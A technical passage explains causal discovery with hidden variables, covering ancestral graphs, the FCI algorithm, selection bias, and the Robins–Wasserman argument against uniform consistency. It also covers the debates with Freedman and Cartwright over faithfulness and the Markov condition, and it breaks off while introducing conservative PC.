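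Richardson and Spirtes (2002), in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, introduced graphs that can represent such cases without drawing the hidden variables. A *maximal ancestral graph*, or MAG, has at most one edge between two variables, and a missing edge means that some set of the other variables separates them. Edges can be directed (X → Y), bidirected (X ↔ Y) or undirected (X — Y). If there is no selection bias, a tail at X on its edge with Y means that X is an ancestor of Y, that is, a direct or indirect cause, and an arrowhead at X means that it is not. The rule for reading off independences is again d-separation, but a collider is now any variable at which two arrowheads meet, including those of bidirected edges.

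An edge in a MAG, even one with a tail, can join two variables that have no direct link. In a trial, for example, assignment to a drug may affect recovery only through actually taking the drug, while the patients' unmeasured health affects both whether they take it and whether they recover. Conditioning on taking the drug blocks the effect of assignment but opens the path through health, so no set of measured variables separates assignment from recovery. The MAG therefore contains the edge assignment → recovery, even though the effect is only indirect.

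Several MAGs can entail the same independences, just as several causal graphs can. A *PAG* (partial ancestral graph) represents all the MAGs in such a Markov equivalence class. Each end of an edge in the PAG has an arrowhead or a tail if every MAG in the class has that mark there, and a circle if they differ.

| Edge in the PAG | Meaning, if there is no selection bias |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, perhaps indirectly, and Y does not cause X |
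| X ↔ Y | neither causes the other, and they share a hidden common cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X, but X may or may not cause Y |
| X o–o Y | X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or neither |

### Arrows that may still be confounded

In a CPDAG, an arrow from X to Y rules out a hidden common cause of the two, because PC assumes there are none. In a PAG, X → Y allows for a hidden variable that affects both, in addition to X causing Y. The correlation between X and Y could then greatly overstate the effect of X on Y.

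Suppose that income affects diet and exercise, both of which affect heart disease. Diet and exercise are independent given income, and income and heart disease are independent given diet and exercise. FCI reports diet → disease ← exercise, and puts circles at both ends of the other two edges. But the same independences would hold if diet affected income, income affected exercise, exercise affected disease, and a hidden gene affected both diet and disease. Diet would then cause heart disease only through income and exercise, and most of its correlation with the disease might come from the gene.

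Some arrows X → Y rule out a hidden common cause of X and Y. Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, identify these *visible* arrows with a test that the philosopher Jiji Zhang introduced. An arrow X → Y is visible if some variable W has an edge with an arrowhead at X but shares no edge with Y. W may also be connected to X by a longer path with an arrowhead at X, if every variable between them is a collider with an arrow into Y.

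The arrow from the breakdown to the lateness is visible, with the radio as W. If a hidden variable affected both the breakdown and the lateness, conditioning on the breakdown would open a path from the radio to the lateness through that variable, and not conditioning on it would leave the path through the breakdown itself open. Nothing could separate the radio from the lateness, but according to the oracle they are separable. So the driver can take the observed difference in lateness between days with and without breakdowns as the effect of breakdowns, without assuming that she measured every common cause.

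### How FCI works

FCI starts like PC but needs an additional round of tests and different orientation rules:

1. Put an edge with a circle at each end between every two variables.
2. Search for separating sets among each variable's neighbours, as PC does, and remove the edge between any two variables that some set separates.
3. Find the colliders provisionally and use them to list, for each variable, other variables further away that could belong to a separating set. Test sets drawn from these lists and remove more edges.
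4. Reset all the marks to circles, then find the colliders as PC does and put arrowheads at them.
5. Apply Zhang's ten rules until none of them changes a mark.

Step 3 is necessary because, with hidden variables, conditioning on neighbours is not always enough to separate two variables. Conditioning on a neighbour may block one path but open another when the neighbour is a collider between two hidden causes. Blocking the new path may require also conditioning on a variable that shares no edge with either of the two being separated. Averin and colleagues note that this step requires more tests and larger conditioning sets.

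For the car, the first stages remove the same three edges that PC removes. Step 4 puts arrowheads at X3 on the edges from X1 and X2, but leaves circles at the other ends. Zhang's first rule, which adapts Meek's Rule 1 to graphs with circles, then orients the last edge as X3 → X4, because X3 is not a collider between X1 and X4.

Rules 2 and 3 adapt Meek's other two rules in the same way. Rule 4 handles a case that arises only with hidden variables. Step 4 does not apply when a variable's two neighbours share an edge, but whether the variable is a collider may still affect the independences. Suppose W and Y share no edge, V has an arrow into Y, and V's edges with W and Z both have arrowheads at V. If Z also has an edge with Y, then Z is either in every set that separates W from Y or in none. If Z is in the separating set that FCI recorded, the rule orients Z → Y, and otherwise V ↔ Z ↔ Y. The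 same test works for longer chains, which Zhang calls discriminating paths.

Rules 5 to 7 apply only if selection bias is possible. Rules 8 to 10 find more tails, and the example of diet and heart disease needs rule 9. Suppose diet does not cause heart disease, so their edge has an arrowhead at diet. Diet is not a collider between disease and income, so diet must cause income. Income is not a collider between diet and exercise, so income must cause exercise. Exercise is not a collider between income and disease, so exercise must cause disease. Diet would then cause disease, which contradicts the supposition.

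In the worst case, the number of tests FCI runs grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if no variable has more than a few neighbours. Even so, in 1995 Spirtes, Meek and Richardson could often run it on up to 100 simulated variables when the true graph had few edges. In *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2011) introduced RFCI, a faster version that runs fewer tests but may give less informative output. They proved that both versions are consistent in sparse graphs with very many variables, and found that the two performed very similarly in simulations.

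### Samples that are not representative

The original proof, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, allowed for hidden common causes but assumed there was no *selection bias*, which occurs when a variable under study affects who is included in the data. A larger sample reduces chance variation but not selection bias, so an independence oracle for a biased sample gives accurate answers about the selected population rather than the one being studied.

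*A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2007) repeats an example attributed to Christopher Meek. A randomised trial tests a useless drug with unpleasant side effects. The side effects are worse for sicker patients, and those who suffer badly enough drop out. The treated patients who remain are therefore healthier on average than the untreated ones, and they recover faster. Treatment and recovery are associated among the patients who stayed, even though they are independent among all who enrolled. Randomisation did not prevent this because the selection happened after treatment was assigned.

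Spirtes, Meek and Richardson represent selection with a variable S that equals 1 for everyone in the sample. The researcher can test only whether variables are independent given S = 1. They prove that FCI remains sound without any change to its steps, as long as we read its output more cautiously. They assume the Markov condition for the whole population and faithfulness for the independences in the selected population. They also assume that both populations have the same causal graph. This last assumption would fail if a drug affected survival only in women and the sample contained only men.

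A cautious reader takes a tail at X on its edge with Y to mean that X causes Y *or* affects selection, and an arrowhead at X to mean that X does neither. The MAG for the drug trial contains the edge treatment → recovery, even though the drug does not affect recovery, because treatment affects who stays in the trial. Similarly, diet in the heart disease example might affect only who joins the study.

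The conclusion about the car is more robust. X3 has arrowheads pointing into it, so it does not affect selection, and the tail on its edge with X4 can only mean that breakdowns cause lateness. Claassen and Heskes give the general rule that, under possible selection bias, an arrow in a PAG shows a definite causal relation if another edge has an arrowhead at the variable where the arrow starts. For two colleagues on the same road, selection bias could explain the link between their lateness instead of a hidden common cause, but neither colleague's lateness causes the other's in either case.

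Much of the later work on using PAGs again assumed no selection. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, removed that assumption. They extended the definition of visible arrows to graphs with selection and gave an algorithm that checks whether a PAG and the biased data together determine the size of an effect. If the algorithm fails, at least one graph in the class leaves the effect undetermined, so no other method could succeed for the whole class. However, this effect is the one in the selected population, which in the drug trial is the patients who stayed.

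Experiments have the same problem, because researchers usually run them on subjects who have already been selected. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) argues that existing methods for learning graphs from experimental data don't account for this selection and therefore produce incorrect conclusions. It provides a sound algorithm that does.

### Zhang's completeness theorem

Soundness does not guarantee that FCI finds every arrowhead and tail common to the whole class. The original algorithm had only the collider step and the first four rules. In 2005, Ali, Richardson, Spirtes and Zhang proved that these find all the common arrowheads, but they do not find all the common tails, which FCI needs to identify something as a cause. In the heart disease example, the original algorithm would have reported only diet o→ disease.

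Zhang (2008), in *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery*, added the remaining six rules and proved that the enlarged algorithm is complete. With a reliable oracle, it finds every aspect of the causal structure that the independences and dependences uniquely determine, even with hidden common causes and selection bias.

To prove this, Zhang had to show that for every remaining circle, the class contains one MAG with a tail there and another with an arrowhead. The result on arrowheads had already established that the MAGs with tails exist. For edges with circles at both ends, Zhang could reuse Meek's argument from the case without hidden variables.

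Edges of the form J o→ K were the hardest part. Zhang starts with a carefully chosen MAG that contains J → K, then changes arrows into bidirected edges one at a time. Each change preserves all the independences, and the last one produces J ↔ K. For the radio's edge, this means that some MAG in the class has the radio causing the breakdown and another has a hidden variable causing both. No method that uses only independences could choose between them, so the circle on that edge is not due to a weakness in FCI.

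I find this the most impressive result in the field because it reduces the question of what independences can reveal to a finite list of rules, but it is easy to overrate. Claassen and Heskes write that the wider research community does not consider the problem solved, because FCI has trouble with large models and its output often seems unreliable on real data. The finished graph also doesn't show which marks depend on a doubtful test.

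### What independences leave out

Zhang's theorem is about conditional independences, but a distribution can contain other evidence about its causes, as in the example of four test scores that all depend on unmeasured intelligence. The scores have no independences among them, so FCI returns all six possible edges with circles at both ends, and its output doesn't identify any causal relationships.

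Suppose, however, that each score is a linear function of intelligence plus independent noise, with coefficients 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and that intelligence has variance 1. The covariance of any two scores is then the product of their coefficients. Split the scores into two pairs, and multiply the covariances of the pairs:

- scores 1 and 2, and scores 3 and 4: 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- scores 1 and 3, and scores 2 and 4: 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
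- scores 1 and 4, and scores 2 and 3: 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The products are equal because each contains all four coefficients. If the scores instead affected each other directly, with an arrow between every pair, the products would differ except by coincidence. These equalities, called *tetrad constraints*, are therefore evidence of a single hidden cause. The psychologist Charles Spearman used them in the early twentieth century.

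Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, found that such constraints can still hold under selection bias if selection depends on a weighted sum of the variables plus noise. They also found that selection can create these constraints. If four variables are independent in the population, but the sample contains only people for whom a weighted sum of the four falls within some range, the same three products are equal in the sample. A researcher who ruled out selection bias too quickly might well infer a hidden cause that doesn't exist.

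Other constraints do not require linearity. In the graph A → B → C → D, with a hidden common cause of B and D, no set of variables separates A from D, so FCI leaves an edge between them. But the sum over b of P(b | a) · P(d | a, b, c) is the same for every value of a, which would generally not be true if A affected D directly. This is a Verma constraint, and it means that A and D would be independent after an intervention on C. An algorithm that checked for this constraint could remove the edge.

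A bidirected edge in a PAG shows that a hidden cause affects both variables, but not what that cause is or whether it also affects others. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) treats detecting hidden variables and finding the relations among them as separate goals, because the second requires further assumptions about how hidden variables affect the measurements.

### Systems with feedback

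The results so far assume that causes do not form cycles, but in many real systems they do. For example, foxes reduce the number of rabbits, and rabbits increase the number of foxes. Mooij and Claassen proved that FCI still gives correct results for a large class of systems with cycles, which researchers had long assumed it would not.

Their theorem covers *simple* structural causal models. These are systems of equations, one for each variable, in which any subset of the equations has exactly one solution for its own variables once the other variables are fixed. The models can include hidden common causes, as well as feedback weak enough to satisfy this condition, but the theorem assumes no selection bias.

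d-separation, the usual rule for reading independences off a graph, no longer works in general. Suppose a disease affects the number of foxes and the supply of grass affects the number of rabbits, so the graph is disease → foxes ⇄ rabbits ← grass. By d-separation, disease and grass are independent given the numbers of foxes and rabbits, but in a nonlinear system they may well be dependent. Mooij and Claassen instead use *σ-separation*. Its one difference from d-separation is that conditioning on a non-collider blocks a path only if the variable has an arrow along that path to something outside its own feedback loop. Foxes and rabbits are in the same loop, so conditioning on them does not separate disease from grass. *σ-faithfulness* is the assumption that every independence in the distribution comes from σ-separation.

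The proof replaces each feedback loop with a group of variables that all share edges but contain no cycle. If an arrow from outside the loop pointed to one member, the new graph has arrows from the same variable to every member. The new graph has the same independences as the original, so FCI's output is the same for both. Because the new graph has no cycles, FCI is sound and complete for it. Mooij and Claassen show that the marks in the output are also correct for the original graph. An arrow X → Y still means that X causes Y and Y does not cause X, so the two are not in a feedback loop together. The conclusion about breakdowns and lateness therefore did not depend on excluding feedback in advance.

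σ-faithfulness is a demanding assumption, however. In linear systems with feedback, and in many discrete ones, d-separation remains valid. Disease and grass then really are independent given foxes and rabbits, although they are not σ-separated, so σ-faithfulness fails and the theorem does not apply. A system can violate it without any coincidence in its parameters, simply by being linear.

*σ-Maximal Ancestral Graphs* (Yao and Mooij, 2025) extends ancestral graphs to systems with both feedback and selection bias. An undirected edge in these graphs can represent either, and the surrounding edges sometimes show which. If an arrowhead points into a group of variables joined by undirected edges, the group must be a feedback loop. If a variable has undirected edges to two others that share no edge with each other, all three must affect selection.

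### Adding what the researcher already knows

A PAG can contain many circles, but a little outside knowledge may settle many of them. For the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4, FCI returns only circles. As with PC, knowing that X1 happened first is enough to orient X2 → X3 and X3 → X4. Both arrows are visible, which rules out a hidden common cause of the two variables each arrow joins. Only the first link remains uncertain, because X1 and X2 may merely share a cause.

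In the heart disease example, if we know that diet does not affect income, the edge between them has an arrowhead at diet. This makes diet → disease visible and rules out the hidden gene (again assuming no selection bias).

*Towards Complete Causal Explanation with Expert Knowledge* (Venkateswaran and Perković, 2024) gives an example with four variables, A, B, C and D, in which the equivalence class contains 35 MAGs and the data alone establish no causal relation. Knowing that C does not cause B reduces the class to 13 MAGs, and in all 13 both A and C are causes of D.

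The rules for adding background knowledge are known to be complete when there are no hidden variables, but with hidden variables, researchers have proved completeness only for particular kinds of knowledge. Wang, Qin and Zhou (2022), in *Sound and Complete Causal Identification with Latent Variables Given Local Background Knowledge*, proved it for the case where an expert supplies every unsettled mark at a given variable. Venkateswaran and Perković add new rules and prove them complete in some further settings. They have no general proof, but they found no case in their simulations where the rules were incomplete.

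Time order is probably the most common kind of background knowledge, since studies that follow people for years provide it. Bang and Didelez (2025), in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*, analysed two ways of using it. The first skips tests that condition on variables too late to be needed, which produces the same PAG with fewer tests. The second also adds arrowheads, because later variables cannot cause earlier ones. They proved that the second method is sound, but it may leave circles that the data and the time order together would settle.

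These results all assume that the outside knowledge is correct. If the true chain were X1 ← X2 ← X3 ← X4, and the researcher wrongly believed that X1 came first, she would conclude from the same rules that X2 causes X3 and X3 causes X4. Both conclusions would be false, and she could not detect the errors from the independences.

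## The sceptical case: no causal conclusions without background knowledge

Statistics students learn that reliably estimating a causal effect from observational data requires knowing the order of events and measuring every *confounder*, meaning every common cause of the supposed cause and its effect. FCI requires neither, yet Spirtes and his colleagues proved that it converges to the truth. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) explains how both can be right. Two of its four authors, Scheines and Spirtes, had helped develop the algorithms, while the other two, James Robins and Larry Wasserman, had argued that such algorithms cannot work without background knowledge. All four agreed that the algorithms converge, but that no sample size guarantees a result close to the truth.

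### A large effect with no correlation

Their first example is about smoking. Let X be the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y a later measure of disease, and Z all the common causes of the two, which nobody has measured. The variables are standardised and the relationships are linear:

X = aZ + noise

Y = bX + cZ + noise

Suppose smoking (X) affects disease (Y) with strength b, and an unmeasured trait (Z) affects smoking with strength a and disease with strength c. If the effects are linear and the variables are standardized, the correlation between smoking and disease is b + ac. If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the correlation is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. The trait makes people smoke more but also protects them from the disease, so smoking would be very harmful yet uncorrelated with the disease.

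An algorithm that assumes faithfulness rules out this case, and concludes from a zero correlation that smoking does not cause the disease. But faithfulness allows near-cancellation. If c is −0.79 instead of −0.8, the distribution is faithful, the effect is still 0.72, and the correlation is 0.009. A researcher would need about 47,000 people for a 50% chance of detecting that correlation at the usual cut-off. If c is −0.7999, she would need about 470 million. With 10,000 people, she would usually find no significant correlation in either case, and wrongly conclude that smoking does not cause the disease.

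With enough data she would detect the correlation and withdraw her conclusion. But the amount she needs depends on how nearly the two paths cancel, and she can't find that out without measuring Z.

### Uniform consistency

By comparison, if we estimate the bias of a coin from 10,000 tosses, the observed share of heads is within 0.01 of the true probability at least about 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. We can therefore choose the number of tosses before knowing anything about the coin. Uniform consistency is a guarantee of this kind.

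Consider a test of whether X affects Y that can answer "effect", "no effect" or "no conclusion". Let θ be the true size of the effect. The test is uniformly consistent if both of these go to zero as the sample grows:

- the highest chance of answering "effect", among all allowed distributions with θ = 0
- for every δ > 0, the highest chance of answering "no effect", among all allowed distributions in which θ is at least δ in absolute value

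Pointwise consistency requires only that the chance of error goes to zero for each distribution separately. The definition of uniform consistency allows a test to miss effects smaller than δ and never counts "no conclusion" as an error. A test that always answered "no conclusion" would pass, so Robins and colleagues consider only tests that settle on a definite answer for at least one distribution.

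Their main theorem is about an exposure X that comes before an outcome Y, with a possible confounder Z. If Z is measured and takes a limited number of values, there are uniformly consistent tests of whether X affects Y. If Z is hidden, there are pointwise consistent tests but no uniformly consistent ones, even if we assume the Markov condition and faithfulness.

Suppose a test eventually answers "no effect" for some distribution in which X and Y are independent. For any sample size n, we can fool it as follows:

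1. Find a distribution that gives almost the same data on X and Y, but in which X has a substantial effect that the hidden Z cancels.
2. If this distribution is unfaithful, change its parameters slightly, so that the cancellation is no longer exact. Make the change so small that n observations are very unlikely to reveal it.
3. Run the test. It uses only X and Y, so it answers "no effect" about as often as before, but now the answer is wrong.

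With a larger sample, the test would handle this distribution correctly, but it would then fail on another one that is closer to exact cancellation. The highest chance of error therefore never goes to zero as the sample grows.

If a test sometimes returns "effect", it is even easier to construct a case where that result is wrong. Let Z take four values, one for each combination of smoker or non-smoker and ill or healthy, and let Z alone determine both smoking (X) and illness (Y). Then X has no effect on Y, but suitable probabilities for the four values can reproduce any data on X and Y.

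### What follows from the theorem

A 95% confidence interval must contain the true effect at least 95% of the time, whichever allowed distribution produced the data. Robins and colleagues prove that no interval can meet this requirement and also shrink to the true effect as the sample grows. In linear Gaussian models, a hidden confounder can make any observed correlation compatible, to any desired precision, with an effect of any size.

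Measuring more variables helps with pointwise consistency, because FCI can sometimes identify a cause from four variables but never from two. But Robins and colleagues prove that for linear Gaussian models, if hidden common causes are possible, no set of additional measured variables allows a uniformly consistent test.

Claims that something *is* a cause are just as fragile. *From Association to Causation via Regression* (Freedman, 1997) gives an example based on work by Robins. X comes before Y, Y comes before Z, and a hidden variable may affect both Y and Z. If X and Z are exactly independent given Y, faithfulness implies that the whole association between Y and Z is causal. But if the covariance of X and Z given Y is 0.00001, the hidden variable may account for the whole association between Y and Z. Distinguishing 0.00001 from zero would take tens of billions of observations.

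PC has the same problem even when there are no hidden common causes, because it must also infer the direction of the arrows. Robins and colleagues show this with a graph of the same shape as the earlier car example, in which breakdowns make the driver late. In a second graph, lateness causes breakdowns, and the flat battery and the empty tank each affect both. Breakdowns have no effect on lateness in this graph, yet it can produce distributions that are faithful to it and as close as we like to those of the first. We can dismiss the second graph because we know about cars, but the algorithms were supposed to work without such background knowledge.

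A randomised experiment avoids the problem because Z no longer affects X. The effect of X is then the difference in outcomes between the two groups. That difference is an association between measured variables, and associations have uniformly consistent tests.

### How likely is it that nothing confounds?

The theorem is about the worst case, and a Bayesian may reply that the worst case is improbable. As the sample grows, the distributions on which the test can still err lie ever closer to exact cancellation, so their probability under any fixed, smooth prior shrinks. A Bayesian who assigns some fixed prior probability to there being no confounding will therefore converge to the right answer when X and Y are independent.

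Robins and Wasserman argue in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge* that this assumes too much. They write that the world contains so many potential common causes that at least one very likely affects both X and Y.

A rough calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior probability that nothing connects X and Y. Suppose that 10,000 people show a correlation of almost exactly zero between X and Y. One hypothesis is that nothing connects X and Y, so the true correlation is exactly zero. The other is that something connects them and every correlation from −1 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The data are about 80 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Someone who began by giving the two hypotheses equal probability should now be about 99% sure that nothing connects X and Y. Someone who gave the first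 hypothesis a probability of 1 in 10,000 should still give it less than 1%. Because the factor of 80 grows only with the square root of the sample size, the second person would need data from nearly 160 million people to reach even odds.

Robins and Wasserman make this precise by letting the prior probability of no confounding shrink as the sample grows. This represents a probability that is small relative to the sample size, not a real change in anyone's beliefs. They prove that if the prior shrinks fast enough, the odds for and against a causal effect never become decisive, even under faithfulness. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or rule out small effects, and that even a large association is not enough to infer causation without subject-matter knowledge.

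Glymour, Spirtes and Richardson replied to them in 1999. Glymour's *Rabbit Hunting* (1999) defends the algorithms on Bayesian grounds against another critic, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. He grants that his methods amount to a prior that gives exact cancellation zero probability, but he doesn't see how anyone could do research with a different prior, because we can always imagine a hidden cause that cancels an effect. If we allowed for that, even a randomised experiment that found no difference would never show that a treatment does nothing, since the groups nearly always differ in something besides the intended treatment.

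This is a good answer to an objection based on exact cancellation, but Robins and Wasserman's argument doesn't depend on exact cancellation. If nearly every pair of variables has a common cause, then faithfulness implies that exact independence almost never occurs, and a correlation near zero is just a small correlation. The dispute therefore depends on how often two variables in a given field are unconnected. In their joint paper, both sides say that the choice of prior depends on subject-matter knowledge, which concedes much of the sceptics' case.

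### Does the theorem matter?

The defenders discussed here accept the theorem. Scheines and Spirtes helped to prove it, and Glymour writes of his algorithms that "the convergence, we now know, is not uniform". But they dispute its importance, partly on the ground that ordinary statistical methods have the same weakness. Researchers routinely run a regression and then drop variables with small coefficients. A zero coefficient indicates a conditional independence, so anyone who reads it as "no effect" is relying on faithfulness. Robins and colleagues note that stepwise regression, and any other method that discards variables because their estimated effects are small, also lacks uniform consistency.

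Even measuring every confounder might not be enough. If the confounders are continuous or take very many values, no uniformly consistent test exists without a further assumption, for example that people with similar confounder values have similar risks.

This reply works against anyone who rejects causal discovery but trusts stepwise regression, but not against Freedman, who rejects both. It also doesn't show that all assumptions are equally doubtful. An epidemiologist who assumes that she has measured the main confounders can defend that assumption with facts about the disease, whereas faithfulness is meant to hold whatever the subject matter.

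Some sceptics claim more than the theorem proves. *Causal Inference*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon's statistics department, has a section headed "Causal Discovery Is Impossible" and dismisses the convergence results as "Panglossian asymptotics". It argues that causal effects cannot be estimated because they depend on unobserved variables. That argument would also rule out estimating effects from randomised trials, where the confounders are unobserved too, yet the notes prove that a trial gives a consistent estimate. An assumption can connect an effect to what we observe, and faithfulness does so in some cases. The sceptics' real objection is that this connection is too fragile to support a guarantee at any sample size.

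Some defenders of causal discovery strengthen faithfulness so that it also excludes near-cancellation, which restores uniform consistency. Others argue that we should ask for the best kind of convergence possible, even if it isn't uniform.

### Freedman's objections

The statistician David Freedman argued that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines assume causation at the start rather than derive it from data, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. The arrows that their algorithm finds represent whatever the arrows in the unknown true graph represent, whether causes or mere associations. This is a correct description of the theorems, and defenders can accept it. They claim that general assumptions about causation, together with data, yield particular causal conclusions that nobody assumed.

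Freedman's second target is the inference from a collider pattern to a cause. Suppose X and Z are independent, each with variance 1, and Y is their sum plus noise of variance 1. PC correctly reports X → Y ← Z. Now suppose instead that Y comes first, with variance 3, and that

X = Y/3 + V₁ − V₂

Z = Y/3 + V₂ − V₃

where V₁, V₂ and V₃ are independent noise terms with variance 1/3. Y now causes X and Z. It contributes 1/3 to their covariance, and V₂, which affects them in opposite directions, contributes −1/3, so they are again independent. The joint distribution of X, Y and Z is exactly the same as before, and any method that sees only this distribution must return the same graph in both cases.

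Faithfulness excludes the second case, and the usual defence of this assumption is that exact cancellation has probability zero. Freedman replies that the models these algorithms look for also have probability zero within a larger class of models. In the smoking example, b = −ac has probability zero if all three coefficients come from a smooth distribution, but so does b = 0. To prefer b = 0, the missing arrow, we must already believe that some variables have no effect on others. That belief is reasonable, but it is a belief about the world that we can't derive from the mathematics. Pearl suggested to Freedman that researchers could repeat a study under slightly different conditions, since this would break an accidental independence but preserve one that comes from the causal structure.

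Freedman also reanalysed the examples that Spirtes and his colleagues had presented as successes. One was the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the US military scores as a weighted sum of subtest scores. The data covered 6,224 people and seven subtests, three of which count towards the AFQT. The program picked out the right three when its input specified that the AFQT doesn't cause the subtests. Freedman got the same answer from an ordinary regression. Of the other four subtests, two had coefficients indistinguishable from zero and two had negative coefficients, which he dismissed because test designers avoid components that lower the total. Without the specified direction, the program made the AFQT a cause of its own components. Even with it, the full graph contained a cycle in which four subtests caused one another.

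Glymour still counts this as a success, because regression alone ruled out only two of the four irrelevant subtests. Both descriptions are accurate, since the program needed less outside help than regression to find the components, but it still needed some, and the rest of its graph was nonsense.

A second example shows the problem of near-independence in real data. The sociologists Timberlake and Williams used data on 72 countries to argue that foreign investment increases political exclusion. Glymour and his colleagues objected that investment and exclusion are uncorrelated once we control for energy development, and that a graph with no arrow from investment to exclusion explains this better. The correlations that Freedman reprints give a partial correlation of −0.02. But with 72 countries, the standard error is about 0.12, so the true value could easily be −0.1 or 0.1. Freedman makes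 the same point about the simple correlation between investment and exclusion, which was −0.175. The data can't distinguish a true value of exactly zero from one of 0.00001, and only exact zero would make Timberlake and Williams's model unfaithful.

Freedman also criticised *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in a 1996 review with the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Korb and Wallace replied in *In search of the philosopher's stone* (1997), as did Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search* (1997). Humphreys and Freedman answered that the theorems imply nothing about samples of realistic size, and that the methods failed in the examples. The 2003 theorem supports the first point insofar as the Markov condition and faithfulness alone give no error bound for a given sample. The AFQT example is too mixed to settle the second.

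Freedman's alternative was to design better studies. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Epidemiologists investigated this possibility by comparing twins instead of making an assumption about unobserved variables. By Freedman's account, the twin data on lung cancer were still sparse in 1997, but those on heart disease and total mortality had made Fisher's hypothesis untenable.

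### Cartwright and the Markov condition

All the impossibility theorems above assume the causal Markov condition. Cartwright rejects it as a general principle, using an example that Glymour quotes. A city buys a chemical for its sewage plant from one of two factories. The cheaper factory uses a genuinely random process that works on 80% of days, and whenever it works it also emits a pollutant. On days when the city uses this factory, the chemical and the pollutant appear together with probability 0.8. If they were independent given the choice of factory, that probability would be 0.64. The factory is their common cause and neither causes the other, yet they remain dependent after conditioning on the factory. In Cartwright's story, the company uses the Markov condition to argue that the pollution must come from the sewage plant's use of the chemical.

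Glymour answers that the company's story is false even within the example. If using the chemical caused the pollution, there would be pollution whichever factory supplied the chemical, and there isn't. This defeats the company's excuse, but the true causal graph still violates the Markov condition. His stronger reply is that the factory is imaginary. We can also imagine an object accelerating past the speed of light, and that doesn't refute relativity. He challenges critics to build a real system without feedback, out of light bulbs, wires or household chemicals, that violates the condition once every cause is included. Apparent violations, he argues, come from leaving out causes, measuring them crudely or mixing different kinds of system. In the factory, the missing variable could be whether the reaction worked that day. But Cartwright assumes that the process is random and that there may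 be no such cause to include.

Glymour defends the condition as a generalisation from experience, which might have rare exceptions. In *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition*, Daniel Hausman and James Woodward (1999) argue, more ambitiously, that the condition is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects, so anyone who gives up one must give up the other. Roughly, if we hold all the direct causes of X fixed, whatever variation remains in X is like the result of an intervention on X alone. If Y still varies with X, X must cause Y. So if X does not cause Y, the two must be independent given X's direct causes, as the Markov condition requires.

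The argument relies on *modularity*, the principle that each causal mechanism can be disrupted without disturbing the others. In the factory, nothing can vary the output of the chemical without also varying the pollutant, unless somebody intervenes after the reaction. Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that there can be causation without modularity. She attacked Hausman and Woodward's argument directly in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002). Hausman and Woodward admitted in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004) that her comments had exposed gaps, and rebuilt the argument. Cartwright replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that the proof was invalid. She added that its premise is only that a relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

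The dispute affects the two algorithms differently. PC would wrongly link the chemical directly to the pollutant. FCI can account for any dependence that remains between two effects of the factory by adding a hidden common cause to the graph. If the two effects are not perfectly correlated, and the distribution is otherwise faithful to the enlarged graph, FCI's output will not wrongly show one as a cause of the other, but it may include a hidden common cause that Cartwright would say does not exist.

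## Weaker or different assumptions in place of faithfulness

Most researchers who use causal graphs accept the Markov condition, but many doubt faithfulness. Some have tried weakening it, and others have replaced it with a different kind of assumption. How much a weaker version helps depends on whether failures of faithfulness are detectable from the data.

### Failures the data can and cannot reveal

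In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes discuss the story of a right-handed terrorist who is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand. He presses it with his left hand instead, and the building explodes. Let X be whether the dog bites, Y which hand he uses (if either), and Z whether there is an explosion. The graph is X → Y → Z. But the explosion is equally likely with or without the bite, so X and Z are independent. They are also independent given Y, as the Markov condition requires.

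No causal graph is faithful to this distribution. X and Z cannot have a direct link, because they are independent. If Y were a collider between them, they would be dependent given Y, and if it were a non-collider, they would be marginally dependent. Neither dependence holds, so a researcher could detect the failure of faithfulness from the oracle's answers alone, without knowing the story. PC doesn't check for this. It removes the edge between X and Z because they are marginally independent. Since their separating set is empty and so excludes Y, it then returns X → Y ← Z, in which the explosion affects which hand he uses.

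Other failures leave no such trace. Suppose that

X1 = N1

X2 = 0.4 · X1 + N2

X3 = 0.8 · X1 + 0.5 · X2 + N3

where the noise terms N1, N2 and N3 are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. X1 could be how long a student studies, X2 her confidence and X3 her exam mark. Studying raises confidence, and both raise the mark. But the mark is a collider. Among students with the same mark, those who studied more tend to have had less of something else that helps, including confidence. With these coefficients the two tendencies cancel exactly. X1 and X2 have covariance 0.4, their covariances with X3 are 1 and 0.9, and X3 has variance 2.25. The covariance of X1 and X2 after adjusting for X3 is therefore

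0.4 − (1 × 0.9) / 2.25 = 0

So X1 and X2 are independent given X3, and there are no other independences. PC returns X1 – X3 – X2 with both edges undirected, which represents three graphs. In all three, the mark causes studying, confidence or both, although in reality it causes nothing. More data would not help, because the distribution is faithful to all three wrong graphs.

Zhang and Spirtes call a failure of faithfulness *undetectable* if the distribution is faithful to some graph other than the true one, and *detectable* if it is faithful to no graph.

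### Conservative PC

PC relies on faithfulness when it removes edges and again when it looks for colliders. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, separate the two parts of the assumption that these steps need:

- **Adjacency-faithfulness.** Two directly linked variables are dependent, whatever set of other variables we condition on.
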